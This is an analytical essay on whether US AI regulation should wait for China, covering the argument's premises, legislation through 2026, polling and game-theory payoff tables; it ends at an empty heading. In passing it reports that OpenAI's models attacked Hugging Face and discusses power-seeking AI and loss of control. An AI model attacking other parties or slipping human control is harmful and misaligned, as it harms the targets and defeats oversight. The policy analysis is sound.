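# Should AI regulation wait for rivals? The fear of falling behind as a political argument

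## What does the argument say, and what must be true for it to hold?

The falling-behind argument is the claim that a country should not restrict its own developers of artificial intelligence (AI) while a rival is free to overtake them. Politicians and company executives make it mostly in the United States, with China as the rival, to oppose laws that would require AI companies to disclose, test, delay or limit what they build. The dispute is mainly about frontier models, those at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the strongest ones, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are some months behind. The American lead is the time the Chinese companies would need to match today's best American model.

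Developers need compute, or processing power, to train and run their models, and it comes mainly from specialised chips. The United States uses export controls to legally restrict sales of advanced chips and chip-making tools to China. Many people oppose AI rules at home but support these controls, and the two positions are consistent because the controls slow China. When DeepSeek's R1 model alarmed Silicon Valley in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the software company Scale AI, called in the same post for the United States to race faster and tighten chip controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order*.

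A separate dispute is over preemption, where a federal law or policy overrides state laws on the same matter. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, a technology investor who served as President Donald Trump's "AI czar", worried in January 2026 that 1,200 different state AI laws could cause the country to lose the AI race. The month before, Trump had signed an order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and made some federal funding depend on states' compliance with a national framework, according to a summary in AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

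### The argument at its strongest

The strongest form of the falling-behind argument starts from the premises that AI is dangerous and that whoever has the most advanced systems will gain a large advantage in war, espionage and trade. If the United States slows down and China does not, an authoritarian government will have the same dangerous systems a little later, beyond the reach of any American regulator. The American rule would then have removed very little of the danger, and the United States would have lost the position from which it might have set terms for everyone else. So a country that cares about safety should want to stay ahead.

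People who take AI's risks seriously have made much of this argument. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025) that the bright future he expects depends on an American-led AI prevailing over an authoritarian one. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and has since called for slower development, warned Congress in 2023 that a pause would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values" (quoted by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, 2025). Sacks argues that American rules would remove little danger. "The real issue is not what the American labs do," he said in Fox Business' *Ex-White House AI czar says US, China could find AI common ground*. He was worried that Chinese models would soon have advanced abilities in cyberattack.

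Moonshot AI lent that point some support in July 2026, when it launched its model Kimi K3 and announced that it would publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) noted that American regulators cannot directly control such a release. Once the weights are published, anyone with enough hardware, including people in America, may be able to run the model.

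Written out as premises, the argument comes to this:

1. The lead matters. It makes a large difference to a country's security or prosperity whether its own developers or a rival's have the best models.
2. Domestic rules shrink the lead. They cost developers enough time, money or compute for the rival to gain ground.
3. The rival will not bind itself.
4. The loss outweighs the risk that the rules remove.

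The conclusion needs all four premises, which fit together as follows. Let d be the number of months a rule delays developers at home, and d′ the number of months the rival's own limits delay the rival. The lead shrinks by d − d′ months. Let L(d − d′) be the harm from losing that much of the lead, and B the harm the rule prevents. The argument succeeds against the rule when L(d − d′) is greater than B.

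If the rival accepts a limit that slows it about as much as the domestic rule slows the home country, d − d′ is close to zero and so is the loss. Such a limit is a comparable commitment, which is why the argument needs the third premise. The argument must also be judged separately for each rule. Even if China signs nothing, a rule that delays the home country by two days and prevents a serious accident can withstand the argument, but one that delays it by a year and prevents very little cannot.

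The fourth premise is usually left unstated, but Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, stated it in an order on military AI quoted in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026): "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means that an AI system does what the people in charge of it intend. Hegseth presented the claim as something to accept, but it is an estimate, and it could be right for one weapon or model and badly wrong for the next.

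### Which rules?

"Regulation" covers measures with very different values of d and B, so it matters which ones are on the table.

Disclosure rules are the lightest, requiring a developer to publish or file information about its models and safety practices. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump rescinded on returning to office in January 2025, contained what Arbel and Tokson call basic safety reporting requirements. Incident reporting rules demand even less until something happens, because a company must tell an authority only when a system has caused or nearly caused harm, as when OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Neither kind of rule delays a release by itself, but both take staff time and may expose secrets.

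Whether testing slows a developer down depends on when it happens. The developer, a government body or an outside evaluator checks whether a model can, for instance, help someone build a weapon. Under Biden, such tests ran through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian standards body, and companies took part voluntarily, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. A test that runs alongside development may cause no delay, but if the release must wait for the result, the test starts to resemble a licence.

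Licensing, or prior approval, means that a company may not release a model, or perhaps even train one, until a regulator agrees. Opponents call this an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves drugs in the United States. Axios reported that Anthropic proposed something close to it in June 2026, with the government having standing authority to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests and penalties that depend on a company's global revenue. Under licensing, the regulator controls the delay, which could be long. Other proposals limit training itself, such as through a cap on compute or an outright pause. Phillips (2026) reported in *Will regulating AI let China get ahead* that Senator Bernie Sanders wants a pause until Congress can create an oversight agency. A pause slows developers down on purpose, so nobody needs to show that it has this effect.

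The falling-behind argument therefore has real force against training limits and licensing, and much less against disclosure and incident reports, though how much time each kind of rule takes in practice is an empirical question. Politicians often do not distinguish between these kinds. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman, warned that "standards" is often a code word for regulations and went on to discuss the harm of a prior-approval process (Lima-Strong 2025, *Transcript*). Prior approval goes much further than standards. Three of the four executives at the hearing, from the chipmaker AMD, the cloud company CoreWeave and Microsoft, had just said that the country needs NIST to set standards, and all four went on to oppose prior approval.

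### Three versions

The four premises leave open when, if ever, the objection to regulation should end. Speakers give three different answers.

For some, the wait to regulate AI ends with victory. On 13 September 2026, a day after Amodei called for a slowdown, a reporter asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation. Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and that "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", according to Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. He also granted that some regulation was necessary, without giving details, and suggested that winning would itself help with the risks. This position, to win first and regulate later, requires a point at which somebody has won. Arbel and Tokson argue that no such point exists, since a contest in AI has no finish line short of conquering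 or permanently disabling the rival. If they are right, the position sets no date for regulation to begin.

Others would drop the objection if the rival accepted limits too. Sacks wrote in January 2025 that Biden's order had hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China would do the same", and added in brackets, "Obviously not." His complaint implies conditional restraint, which means accepting a limit only if the rival does, as opposed to unilateral restraint, which means accepting it whatever the rival does. But while Sacks criticised Biden for not asking, he did not promise to accept limits if China had agreed to them.

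A third group objects only to rules that slow development. Altman told Cruz's committee in May 2025 that keeping the lead required, among other things, "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) describes how Altman, who had endorsed licensing for certain models before the same chamber two years earlier, now called prior approval "disastrous". But when a senator asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no, "some policy is good". This version of the argument is the mildest towards rules that cause little delay. Taken literally, it is also very strict, because it drops the fourth premise and rejects a rule that causes a month's delay however much harm the rule would prevent.

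The same person can hold different versions of the argument in different months, or in the same week. In July 2026, Trump was weighing tighter controls while insisting on staying ahead of China (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Trump weighs tighter AI controls but warns against falling behind China*). Responding to Kimi K3 that month, Sacks complained that the rest of the world "won't play by our rules" but also favoured "addressing risks in a targeted way". By September, Altman was writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and asking for government help with international coordination (ABC News, 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*).

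The argument is hard to answer because the people who make it want different things. A treaty with China would satisfy someone who wants reciprocity but not someone who wants to win. A disclosure law that costs companies little should satisfy Altman, judging by his position in 2025, but someone who strictly insists on reciprocity could still refuse it.

### A condition with four blanks

Of the three positions, only "regulate if the rival does" offers the prospect of a deal. Stating that position in full would mean specifying who must commit to what before the United States limits its developers, how compliance would be checked, and what the United States would do until then. The politicians and executives who make the argument rarely give any of these details.

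Statements of the argument differ on who has to commit. In January 2025 Sacks named China. In July 2026 it was "the rest of the world", whose agreement is much harder to get. Even "China" could mean the government, the few companies that train large models, or the military.

It is also unclear what the commitment would have to contain. Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require companies that offer generative AI to the public to file their algorithms and undergo security assessments, as Abiri recounts, and to uphold "core socialist values". It is hard to say whether these rules are "the same" as Biden's reporting requirements, because they are stricter on content but may do little about the dangers that American legislators have in mind. Without a standard for what counts as comparable, people can disagree about whether China has already met the condition or has not begun to.

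Verification is the means by which each party checks that the others are keeping an agreement. How good it must be depends on breakout time, which is how long a party that abandons the agreement needs to gain an advantage that matters. If cheating takes a year to give a party that advantage, inspectors who would catch it within three months may be good enough, but they would be too slow if it took two weeks. Someone who demands "verifiable" limits without giving a breakout time has not said how good verification must be.

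The last blank, what happens in the meantime, is the easiest to overlook. Waiting is also a policy, and it lets companies keep training and releasing models whether or not diplomats are negotiating. Any harm the rule would have prevented still happens.

A condition with these blanks can never be met, because it has no terms to satisfy. Whatever Beijing does, an American politician can reply that the wrong body signed, that the limit is too weak, or that nobody can check it. Even if the politician is sincere, Chinese officials cannot tell what to offer, American negotiators cannot tell what to ask for, and voters cannot tell whether anyone has broken their word. Although the condition sounds like an offer, its practical result is the same as refusing to regulate at all.

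An agreement between rivals can specify the parties and the subject. In late 2024, for example, Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to keep AI away from nuclear weapons systems. Sacks has cited that agreement as evidence that the two countries can find common ground.

### Abiri's critique

The main scholarly attack on this way of thinking is "Mutually Assured Deregulation", by Abiri, who teaches at Peking University's School of Transnational Law. Abiri coined the term "regulation sacrifice" for giving up safety oversight to win an AI race, and sums up the doctrine as "win first, tidy up later". The title plays on mutually assured destruction because, if every country removes its safeguards to get ahead of the others, all of them are exposed to the same accidents and weapons.

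According to Abiri, the doctrine rests on three premises. The first is that a burst of fast, unregulated development will produce a lead that rivals cannot quickly close. Supporters point to the enormous cost of data centres, export controls on chips, and the difficulty of switching models once customers have built one into their software. But knowledge leaks, which makes a lead harder to keep. For example, distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets a follower catch up cheaply.

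The second premise is that licensing, mandatory testing and disclosure slow developers enough that removing them would make a real difference in the race. Abiri calls this premise "low drag", a confusing label because it sounds like the claim that rules impose little burden.

The last condition is that reaching the frontier first adds more security than a hasty, lightly governed release takes away. Abiri divides this question by time: cyberattacks and AI-generated disinformation in the near term, help with biological weapons in the medium term, and loss of control over artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) in the long term.

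Low drag corresponds to the second of the four premises above, and net security benefit to the fourth. Durable lead is a more demanding form of the first. Abiri's list omits the third, the claim that the rival will not bind itself, which makes the critique more radical than it may look. Abiri takes the race as given and asks whether deregulating is beneficial. If it is not, the United States should regulate without waiting for comparable commitments from China, even if China never makes them.

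But the doctrine that Abiri attacks is extreme. It holds that every extra month of speed is worth more to national security than "any risk reduction" that near-term oversight could achieve. Altman did not go that far in 2025, and someone who objects only to licensing can accept that some risk reductions are worth a delay and still object to licensing.

People also disagree about whether the lead has to be durable. Abiri reasons that an advantage lasting only months is not worth a permanent sacrifice of safety. Sacks draws the opposite conclusion from the same short lead. In June 2026, he said in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* that the United States is only six to nine months ahead, "so really, every month counts". They could agree on the exact size of the lead and still disagree about regulation, because they differ on how much each month of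 it is worth.

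## How has the argument been used in American politics?

In April 2018, senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, about how the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of the site's users. Some of them wanted privacy rules. Zuckerberg agreed that companies should ask for special consent before using something as sensitive as facial recognition, but warned that American firms had to stay free to innovate in that area or "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American technology companies began around this time to use competition with China to head off regulation. Congress passed no general privacy law in the years that followed. The China warning was probably only part of the reason, since members also disagreed about whether a federal law should override state ones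 and whether individuals could sue.

For several years after that, fear of China did more to increase the government's involvement in AI than to limit it. In 2021 a federal commission led by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, recommended a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chip-making equipment. Biden's administration imposed sweeping chip controls in October 2022, and a year later Biden signed the executive order with the safety reporting requirements. Axios reporters, quoted in Transformer, wrote that every background conversation with Biden's top officials "came back to China". Those officials still regulated American developers, so people can believe wholeheartedly in the race and reject the falling-behind argument.

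### California's SB 1047

The first big test of the argument in a debate over frontier models came in California in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for catastrophic dangers before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their legislators and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Marc Andreessen, one of the firm's founders, had already written that the greatest risk of AI was Chinese global dominance.

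The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. His main stated objection was that the bill singled out models for their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. It is impossible to tell how much the opponents' argument about China influenced the veto.

### Trump's first year back

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the same day the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. A week later, Sacks said R1 showed Trump had been right. This gave the administration a better justification for the repeal, but R1 cannot have been the reason for it, because the Republican platform had promised it the previous summer.

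In February, Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." He also warned other countries against partnering with authoritarian governments on technology. The United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, which China did sign. The declaration was not binding, so China gave up very little by signing. Still, its signature meant that nobody could object to this declaration on the grounds that China would stay out of it.

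In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. The American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, ran advertisements that year about the race with China, and its chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Cruz, who had led the effort to get it through the Senate, also voted to remove it.

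Although the moratorium lost overwhelmingly, the vote was a poor test of the falling-behind argument, because a senator who was very worried about China could still have opposed the text itself. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank that opposed the moratorium, attributes its failure to serious drafting flaws and procedural problems. Cruz's staff had to rework the text awkwardly to meet the Senate's rules for budget bills, and used language so vague that it reached further than they publicly claimed.

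After Congress refused to preempt state AI laws, Trump tried to do part of this by executive order in December 2025. The order presented AI as a race with adversaries and state regulation as an obstacle to winning it. Besides the task force and the funding conditions, it directed two White House advisers to recommend a uniform federal framework, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025). The administration can use such an order to sue states and withhold some money, but a president cannot repeal state laws, so full preemption still needs Congress.

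### Trump's changing position in 2026

Trump postponed an executive order on AI oversight in May 2026, but by July he was considering tighter controls. In September, heads of leading AI companies themselves called for a slowdown, but Trump refused, citing the US lead over China. That month he also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

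A few weeks later, Trump announced that several major developers had agreed to follow safety principles, including independent audits. The agreements were voluntary and specified no consequences for companies that broke them, according to 商傳媒's Chinese-language summary of Reuters reporting, *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026). In early November, Reuters quoted Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

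These remarks conflict less than they seem to. Trump has been willing to accept voluntary safeguards but has mostly resisted those a regulator could enforce. The November condition, that guardrails must not leave America far behind, is also milder than a demand that America win first, since it would allow a rule that caused only a short delay. But Trump has not said how large a gap he would accept.

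### Where Congress stands in December 2026

Congress has passed neither a federal preemption law nor a safety law for frontier models. Several drafts combine the two, so that companies would accept some federal duties in return for relief from state ones.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft AI bill. It would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Steve Scalise, the House Republican leader, said he would look to the House Energy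 and Commerce Committee and its chairman, Brett Guthrie, for AI legislation, rather than to Obernolte. But Scalise supported preemption of "bad local policies" because he was against "any form of preventing innovation in America", the Miami Herald reported.

Senate negotiators went further in September with a draft that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The bipartisan proposal was close to licensing, at a time when the president was calling for speed. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the senators might not manage to introduce a bill before the election. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had meanwhile been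 pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) linked the lack of consensus to Trump's opposition.

The Democrats then won both chambers in the November midterms and will take control in January 2027. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reports that Trahan plans one bill requiring independent experts to evaluate leading models against safety standards and another clarifying when companies are liable for harm their systems cause. McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expects stiff opposition from the administration. The Democrats do not have the two-thirds of both chambers needed to override a veto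 on their own, but they could also attach AI rules to bills that must pass every year. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, says "The probability of legislation is much higher than people anticipate" and thinks a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition.

Some Democrats have stopped engaging with the China argument. On 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper wrote to Senators Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen about the race for Senate majority leader, saying that the next leader should have a "day-one plan" for regulation. The letter (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026) proposes a system of third-party evaluation and a select committee on AI. It also suggests that the Senate consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable AI systems without people directing the work. Such a ban would be among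 the most restrictive rules anyone in Congress has suggested, and the United States could plausibly lose much of its lead if China did not adopt it too. The letter does not mention China. Ignoring the argument may be good politics inside the Democratic caucus, but it leaves the strongest objection to the ban unanswered.

### Who promotes the argument, and what do they gain?

Transformer's article draws on a paper that its author wrote with AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Transformer editor Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell. They trace how technology companies have used the race with China in advertisements, testimony and policy papers. They mainly argue that companies have invoked the race to support whatever they wanted. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that this was an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and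 you can get it done".

In 2017, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". In its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan in 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Defence companies have made similar appeals. Alexandr Wang's Scale AI and the software company Palantir urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and both won large military contracts.

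Nvidia and Anthropic disagree about how to beat China, and each company's position fits its business. Nvidia, which sells most of the advanced chips used for AI, calls export controls "misguided" and argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and does not sell chips, wants tighter controls. David Sacks sided with Nvidia and defines winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". Selling chips to a rival counts as progress toward that goal, but it looks more like a mistake if the goal is to be the first to build artificial general intelligence.

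Self-interest does not explain everything, though. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed giving the government power to block Anthropic's own models, which a company that wanted only to escape regulation would not have done. A cynic might reply that a rich company can bear strict rules more easily than its smaller competitors can. Transformer has interests too, because its main funder, Coefficient Giving, supports work on catastrophic risks from AI and also funded two of the research organisations that helped to shape Biden's policy on China.

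Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analyzed six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented, then grouped passages of testimony into themes. Industry witnesses and senators shared three beliefs: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that nobody can stop its development, and that American companies are building it in line with the country's values and interests. Leach calls the last of these "AI nationalism".

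Leach quotes William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, who told senators to balance concerns about security and misuse against "preserving the U.S. lead". Rijul Gupta, who runs the company DeepMedia, warned senators against adopting China's "state-driven approach" to regulation. Leach groups the two under one theme, but their arguments differ. Dally treats China as a competitor that might overtake America, while Gupta treats it as a bad example that America might copy. Someone who shares Gupta's worry would have no reason to change their mind if China accepted limits on AI, because the state would be imposing those limits too.

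Leach also finds a contradiction in the industry's testimony, since witnesses described AI as unstoppable and yet so fragile that regulation could stall it. The two claims are consistent if AI is certain to be developed somewhere but American law affects whether it is developed in America first, as the falling-behind argument assumes.

The study is at best suggestive evidence of industry influence. Leach selected representative passages and did not count how often each theme came up, so it is unclear how much of the 15 hours the themes took up. The transcripts also cannot show whether senators learned these beliefs from companies or already held them. Nor did the beliefs determine what senators did later. Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings, said at one of them that a pause in AI development was not going to happen. Three years later, he was the Democrat pressing alongside Hawley for a vote.

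Companies and their executives have also spent money on elections, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched one called Leading the Future in August 2025. It raised more than $100 million to back politicians who favour the AI industry and to fight policies that, in its view, would let China lead the world in AI. Meta launched two more, one to influence AI policy in California and another to back state candidates who share its positions.

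It is hard to say what the spending achieved. The party that promises more regulation won Congress, and in Michigan Abdul El-Sayed won a Senate seat after calling for an independent agency to police AI companies. But voters had many reasons to turn against the president's party, and super PACs often care more about a few primaries and committee seats than about who wins overall. Investors did think regulation had become more likely. Technology shares fell sharply two days after the election, partly because investors feared that the new Congress would slow AI development, Claims Journal reported.

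A company that would profit from weaker rules can still be right that strict ones would help China, just as a drug company can be right that its drug works. Many people who make the argument are also sincere, as Transformer acknowledges. It is hard to tell who is sincere from their investments, because someone who believes the argument might invest in the same things as someone who only wants to profit from it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a widely read essay in 2024 arguing that the free world's survival depended on beating China to artificial general intelligence, then started a hedge fund that invests in the chips, energy and data centres needed to build it.

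The companies' interests matter most when outsiders cannot check their claims. If a developer tells Congress that a testing rule would delay its next model by a year, legislators cannot see the internal schedules behind that estimate, and the developer benefits if they accept a high one. This conflict of interest is a good reason to look for independent evidence on the second premise, that rules shrink the lead, but a much weaker reason to dismiss the first, since governments and outside researchers can compare American and Chinese models.

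### How persuasive is it?

Some states have regulated frontier models despite the argument. In September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, days after Trump's order against state laws.

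Both laws mainly require disclosure and incident reporting, and the falling-behind argument is weakest against rules of that kind. SB 1047 would have required more, and it failed. That fits the idea that opponents can defeat heavy rules more easily than light ones, though three bills in two states are too few to prove it. The wider record adds little evidence. Pluribus News cites a Future of Privacy Forum report which found that 9.5% of state bills affecting private-sector AI passed in 2025, but most bills of any kind fail in American legislatures, and many of the AI bills had nothing to do with frontier models.

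Polls show large majorities for regulation, including among Republicans. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less. Support for more was 74% among Democrats, 61% among Republicans and 56% among independents. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. But almost everyone likes safety when it appears to require no sacrifice, so these results are weak evidence about the falling-behind argument, which concerns what people would give up for safety.

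Some polls have asked people to choose between AI safety and innovation. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters in mid-September, asked "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" Safety got 76% and innovation 12%, and even Republicans chose safety by 73% to 18%. But respondents could choose safety without accepting any particular delay, and innovation is not the same as a lead over China.

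A 2025 Gallup survey made the tradeoff between safety and speed explicit. Gallup ran it with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group associated with Eric Schmidt that campaigns for America to outcompete China. About 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop it as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. This is much better evidence that people would accept slower development for the sake of safety, but the question did not mention a rival.

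*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on a September 2026 survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. In the survey, 64% of adults said that AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. About 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half thought the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. However, people rated each goal separately, so the results don't show which they would choose if human control and competition with China conflicted.

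The large majority disappears when the question includes falling behind. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll in which 63% said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk. Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritise keeping the lead. The polls had different samples and questions, so the mention of rivals may not be the only reason for the difference. A pollster could test this by randomly splitting one sample in half and asking both halves the same question, but mentioning China to only one.

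The polls suggest that the argument can persuade a large minority, and perhaps half the public, when someone puts it to them directly. Without that prompt, most people want regulation and do not rank competition with China especially high. That gives opponents of regulation a good reason to keep bringing China up, and may explain why Hickenlooper did not.

Politicians have to consider how much voters care, as well as what they prefer. Navigator Research found that people increasingly wanted the president and Congress to prioritise AI, but still ranked it below inflation and the economy. In the November midterms, more than half of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to exit polls cited in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026). Some of those voters were probably thinking about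 their electricity bills, which data centres can push up, and had no view on whether a government should be able to block a frontier model.

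## When is it rational to wait for a rival?

Suppose the United States is considering a safety rule that China has not adopted. The rule would make an AI disaster less likely, but it would slow American developers and so make China more likely to end up with the better AI. Whether the United States should adopt the rule depends on four numbers.

### One country's choice

B, the harm a rule prevents, is the fall in the chance of a disaster multiplied by how bad the disaster would be. L, the harm from a smaller lead, is the rise in the chance of losing the race multiplied by how bad losing would be. A unilateral rule therefore pays if:

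fall in disaster risk × harm of disaster > rise in chance of losing × harm of losing

Suppose a testing rule cuts the risk of a disaster from 10% to 8%, and the disaster would do 100 units of harm. The rule then prevents 2 units of expected harm. If it also raises the chance of losing the AI race to China from 20% to 23%, it breaks even when losing would do 2 ÷ 0.03, or about 67, units of harm. The United States should therefore adopt the rule alone if losing would be less than two-thirds as bad as the disaster. Otherwise, it should wait for China or look for a rule that raises the chance of losing by less.

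Small changes to the inputs can reverse the answer. If the rule raised the chance of losing by only one percentage point, the break-even harm would be 200, and the rule would be worth adopting unless losing was more than twice as bad as the disaster. But if Chinese developers could cause most of the same disasters, the American rule might cut the risk by only half a point. With the original three-point rise in the chance of losing, the break-even harm would then be 17. Sacks in effect makes this point when he says the American labs are not the real issue.

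People dispute all of these numbers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects many of the disagreements, including two views on the harm of losing. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than lag behind a rival, much as some Cold Warriors said "better dead than Red". Officials who think that way put the harm of losing at 100 or more. The political scientist James Fearon is less worried, arguing that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A country that lost the race would then keep its most important protection.

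Estimates of the disaster risk are no more certain. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50% or more. But power-seeking AI might not cause a disaster, and the calculation depends on how much a particular rule would reduce the risk, which the survey does not show.

Some people think that a lead itself makes AI safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it for extra alignment work at the critical moment. If so, a rule that uses up some of the lead today leaves less for that work later, and reduces the risk by less than it seems to. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes the American government would choose to use its lead for safety, and that Trump's administration has shown little concern about alignment. A lead improves safety only if the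 country uses it for that purpose, and adopting a safety rule is one way to do so.

They also doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence. If it isn't, a short American delay would barely change the chance of losing. But they warn that China may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe the United States is racing. The calculation above leaves this out because it treats China's behaviour as fixed.

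### Three games

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose two countries each decide whether to restrain their AI developers or race. The table shows how good each outcome is for a country, where higher numbers are better. The numbers are the same for both countries.

| Game | Both restrain | Race while the rival restrains | Both race | Restrain while the rival races |
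|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Assurance game | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Restraint always best | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a country does better by racing whether its rival shows restraint (4 against 3) or races (1 against 0). Both countries therefore race and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had shown restraint. If they choose only once and cannot make an enforceable deal, it is rational for a country not to restrain itself first.

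However, the same payoffs undermine the promise that usually comes with waiting. Suppose the United States promises to restrain its developers once China does. If China then restrains its own, the United States gets 4 by racing and only 3 by keeping its word. China can see this, so it has no reason to go first. Someone who believes that the two countries are in a one-off prisoner's dilemma should ask for a deal that binds both at once, rather than for China to move first.

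The assurance game is more hopeful because a country prefers restraint if its rival holds back (4 against 3) and prefers to race only if the rival races (2 against 0). If p is the probability that the rival will hold back, restraint is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so restraint is better when p is above two-thirds. The obstacle is doubt about the other side rather than temptation, so evidence of China's intentions could be enough to change American policy. Reducing the harm from misplaced trust also helps. If restraint against a racing rival were worth 1 instead of 0, perhaps because the government could suspend its rule quickly, p would only have to exceed one-half.

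In the last game, restraint is best whatever the rival does. The United States still has a reason to negotiate, because its payoff is 4 if China also shows restraint and 1 if China doesn't. But it has no reason to wait or to make its own rule conditional on China's. This game would apply to a disclosure law that delays nobody, and to any rule that fits Abiri's claim that well-designed regulation often speeds up innovation.

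The same two countries can face different incentives for different rules. A pause in training could be a prisoner's dilemma, while incident reporting is a case where each country does better by regulating, whatever the other does.

### Which game are the United States and China in?

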